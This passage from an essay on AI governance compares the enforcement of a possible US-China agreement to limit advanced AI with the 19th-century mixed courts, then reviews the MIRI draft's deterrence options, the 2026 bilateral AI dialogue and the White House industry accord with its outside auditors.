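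The mixed courts had British power behind them, and no choice of panel or tie-break rule can give an AI agreement the same backing. Britain's navy dominated the sea, and Britain paid Spain and Portugal to sign. When Portugal and Brazil refused the terms Britain wanted, Parliament sent their ships to British courts under the Acts of 1839 and 1845. The mixed courts' judgments had effect partly because everyone knew Britain could use its own courts instead.

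Neither the United States nor China could treat the other like this. Both have nuclear weapons, so a strike on a data centre could start a catastrophic war. Control over advanced chips gives the United States some leverage, but perhaps less than it once did. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips they may legally buy, because China is building up its own supply. He also thought China's chipmakers were probably many years behind.

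Answering a breach in kind is risky too. When Russia stopped inspections, the United States could withhold its own without much immediate danger. But if China secretly trained a banned model, responding in kind would mean American companies resuming training. Anyone who supported the agreement because they feared superintelligence would think this made everyone less safe.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to give each country leverage over the other. Each could install switches that would let it permanently shut down the other's data centres, or both could use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Countries could also put important data centres in a third state, which could confiscate them if a country withdrew. The draft omits all of these in favour of "minimal deterrence methods". The switches would be especially dangerous, because a mistaken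 accusation or a successful hacker could disable much of a country's computing before anyone had ruled on whether it had broken the agreement.

Britain's dealings with the United States are a better guide to an AI agreement between equals than its treatment of Portugal. Britain could not force the Americans to accept searches, and they agreed only in 1862, when Lincoln's government had its own reasons to want the treaty. An AI agreement between equals would likewise depend on both governments wanting the limits. While they did, a panel could settle honest misunderstandings before they grew, but a ruling probably wouldn't make a government keep to the limits once it stopped wanting them.

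Together, though, the United States and China could put heavy pressure on everyone else. The MIRI draft relies on this pressure to bring other countries in, and also offers them security and access to AI infrastructure. Those countries would have less say than Brazil had in the mixed courts, where it could appoint a judge. A state outside the Executive Council could suggest amendments and might be invited to join a discussion, but would have no vote.

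### The dialogue and the accord of 2026

The United States and China are a long way from any such agreement. In September 2026 their trade talks included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither statement mentions verification or a way to settle disputes.

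One government would use an incident channel to warn the other about an accident, such as an AI system breaking into foreign computers, whereas a tribunal would handle a disputed breach, which begins with an accusation. Even the channel is unfinished. Paul Triolo, an analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each country first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree which ones to pass on. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

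After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or how they would apply. Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

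Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage path to the agreement they propose, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Negotiations on training limits, and tests of how to verify them, come only in the third stage. Judging by public evidence, the United States and China have begun parts of the first two stages.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is domestic and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers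 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027.

The accord comes closer to verification than the dialogue because an outside auditor will examine the company's safeguards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method. If an auditor reports a problem, the company's own board committee is responsible for having it fixed. The published terms set no penalty and name no outside body to settle disputes between a company and its auditor. They also give China no right to see the auditors' reports, which would be useful evidence if the two countries ever had limits to enforce.
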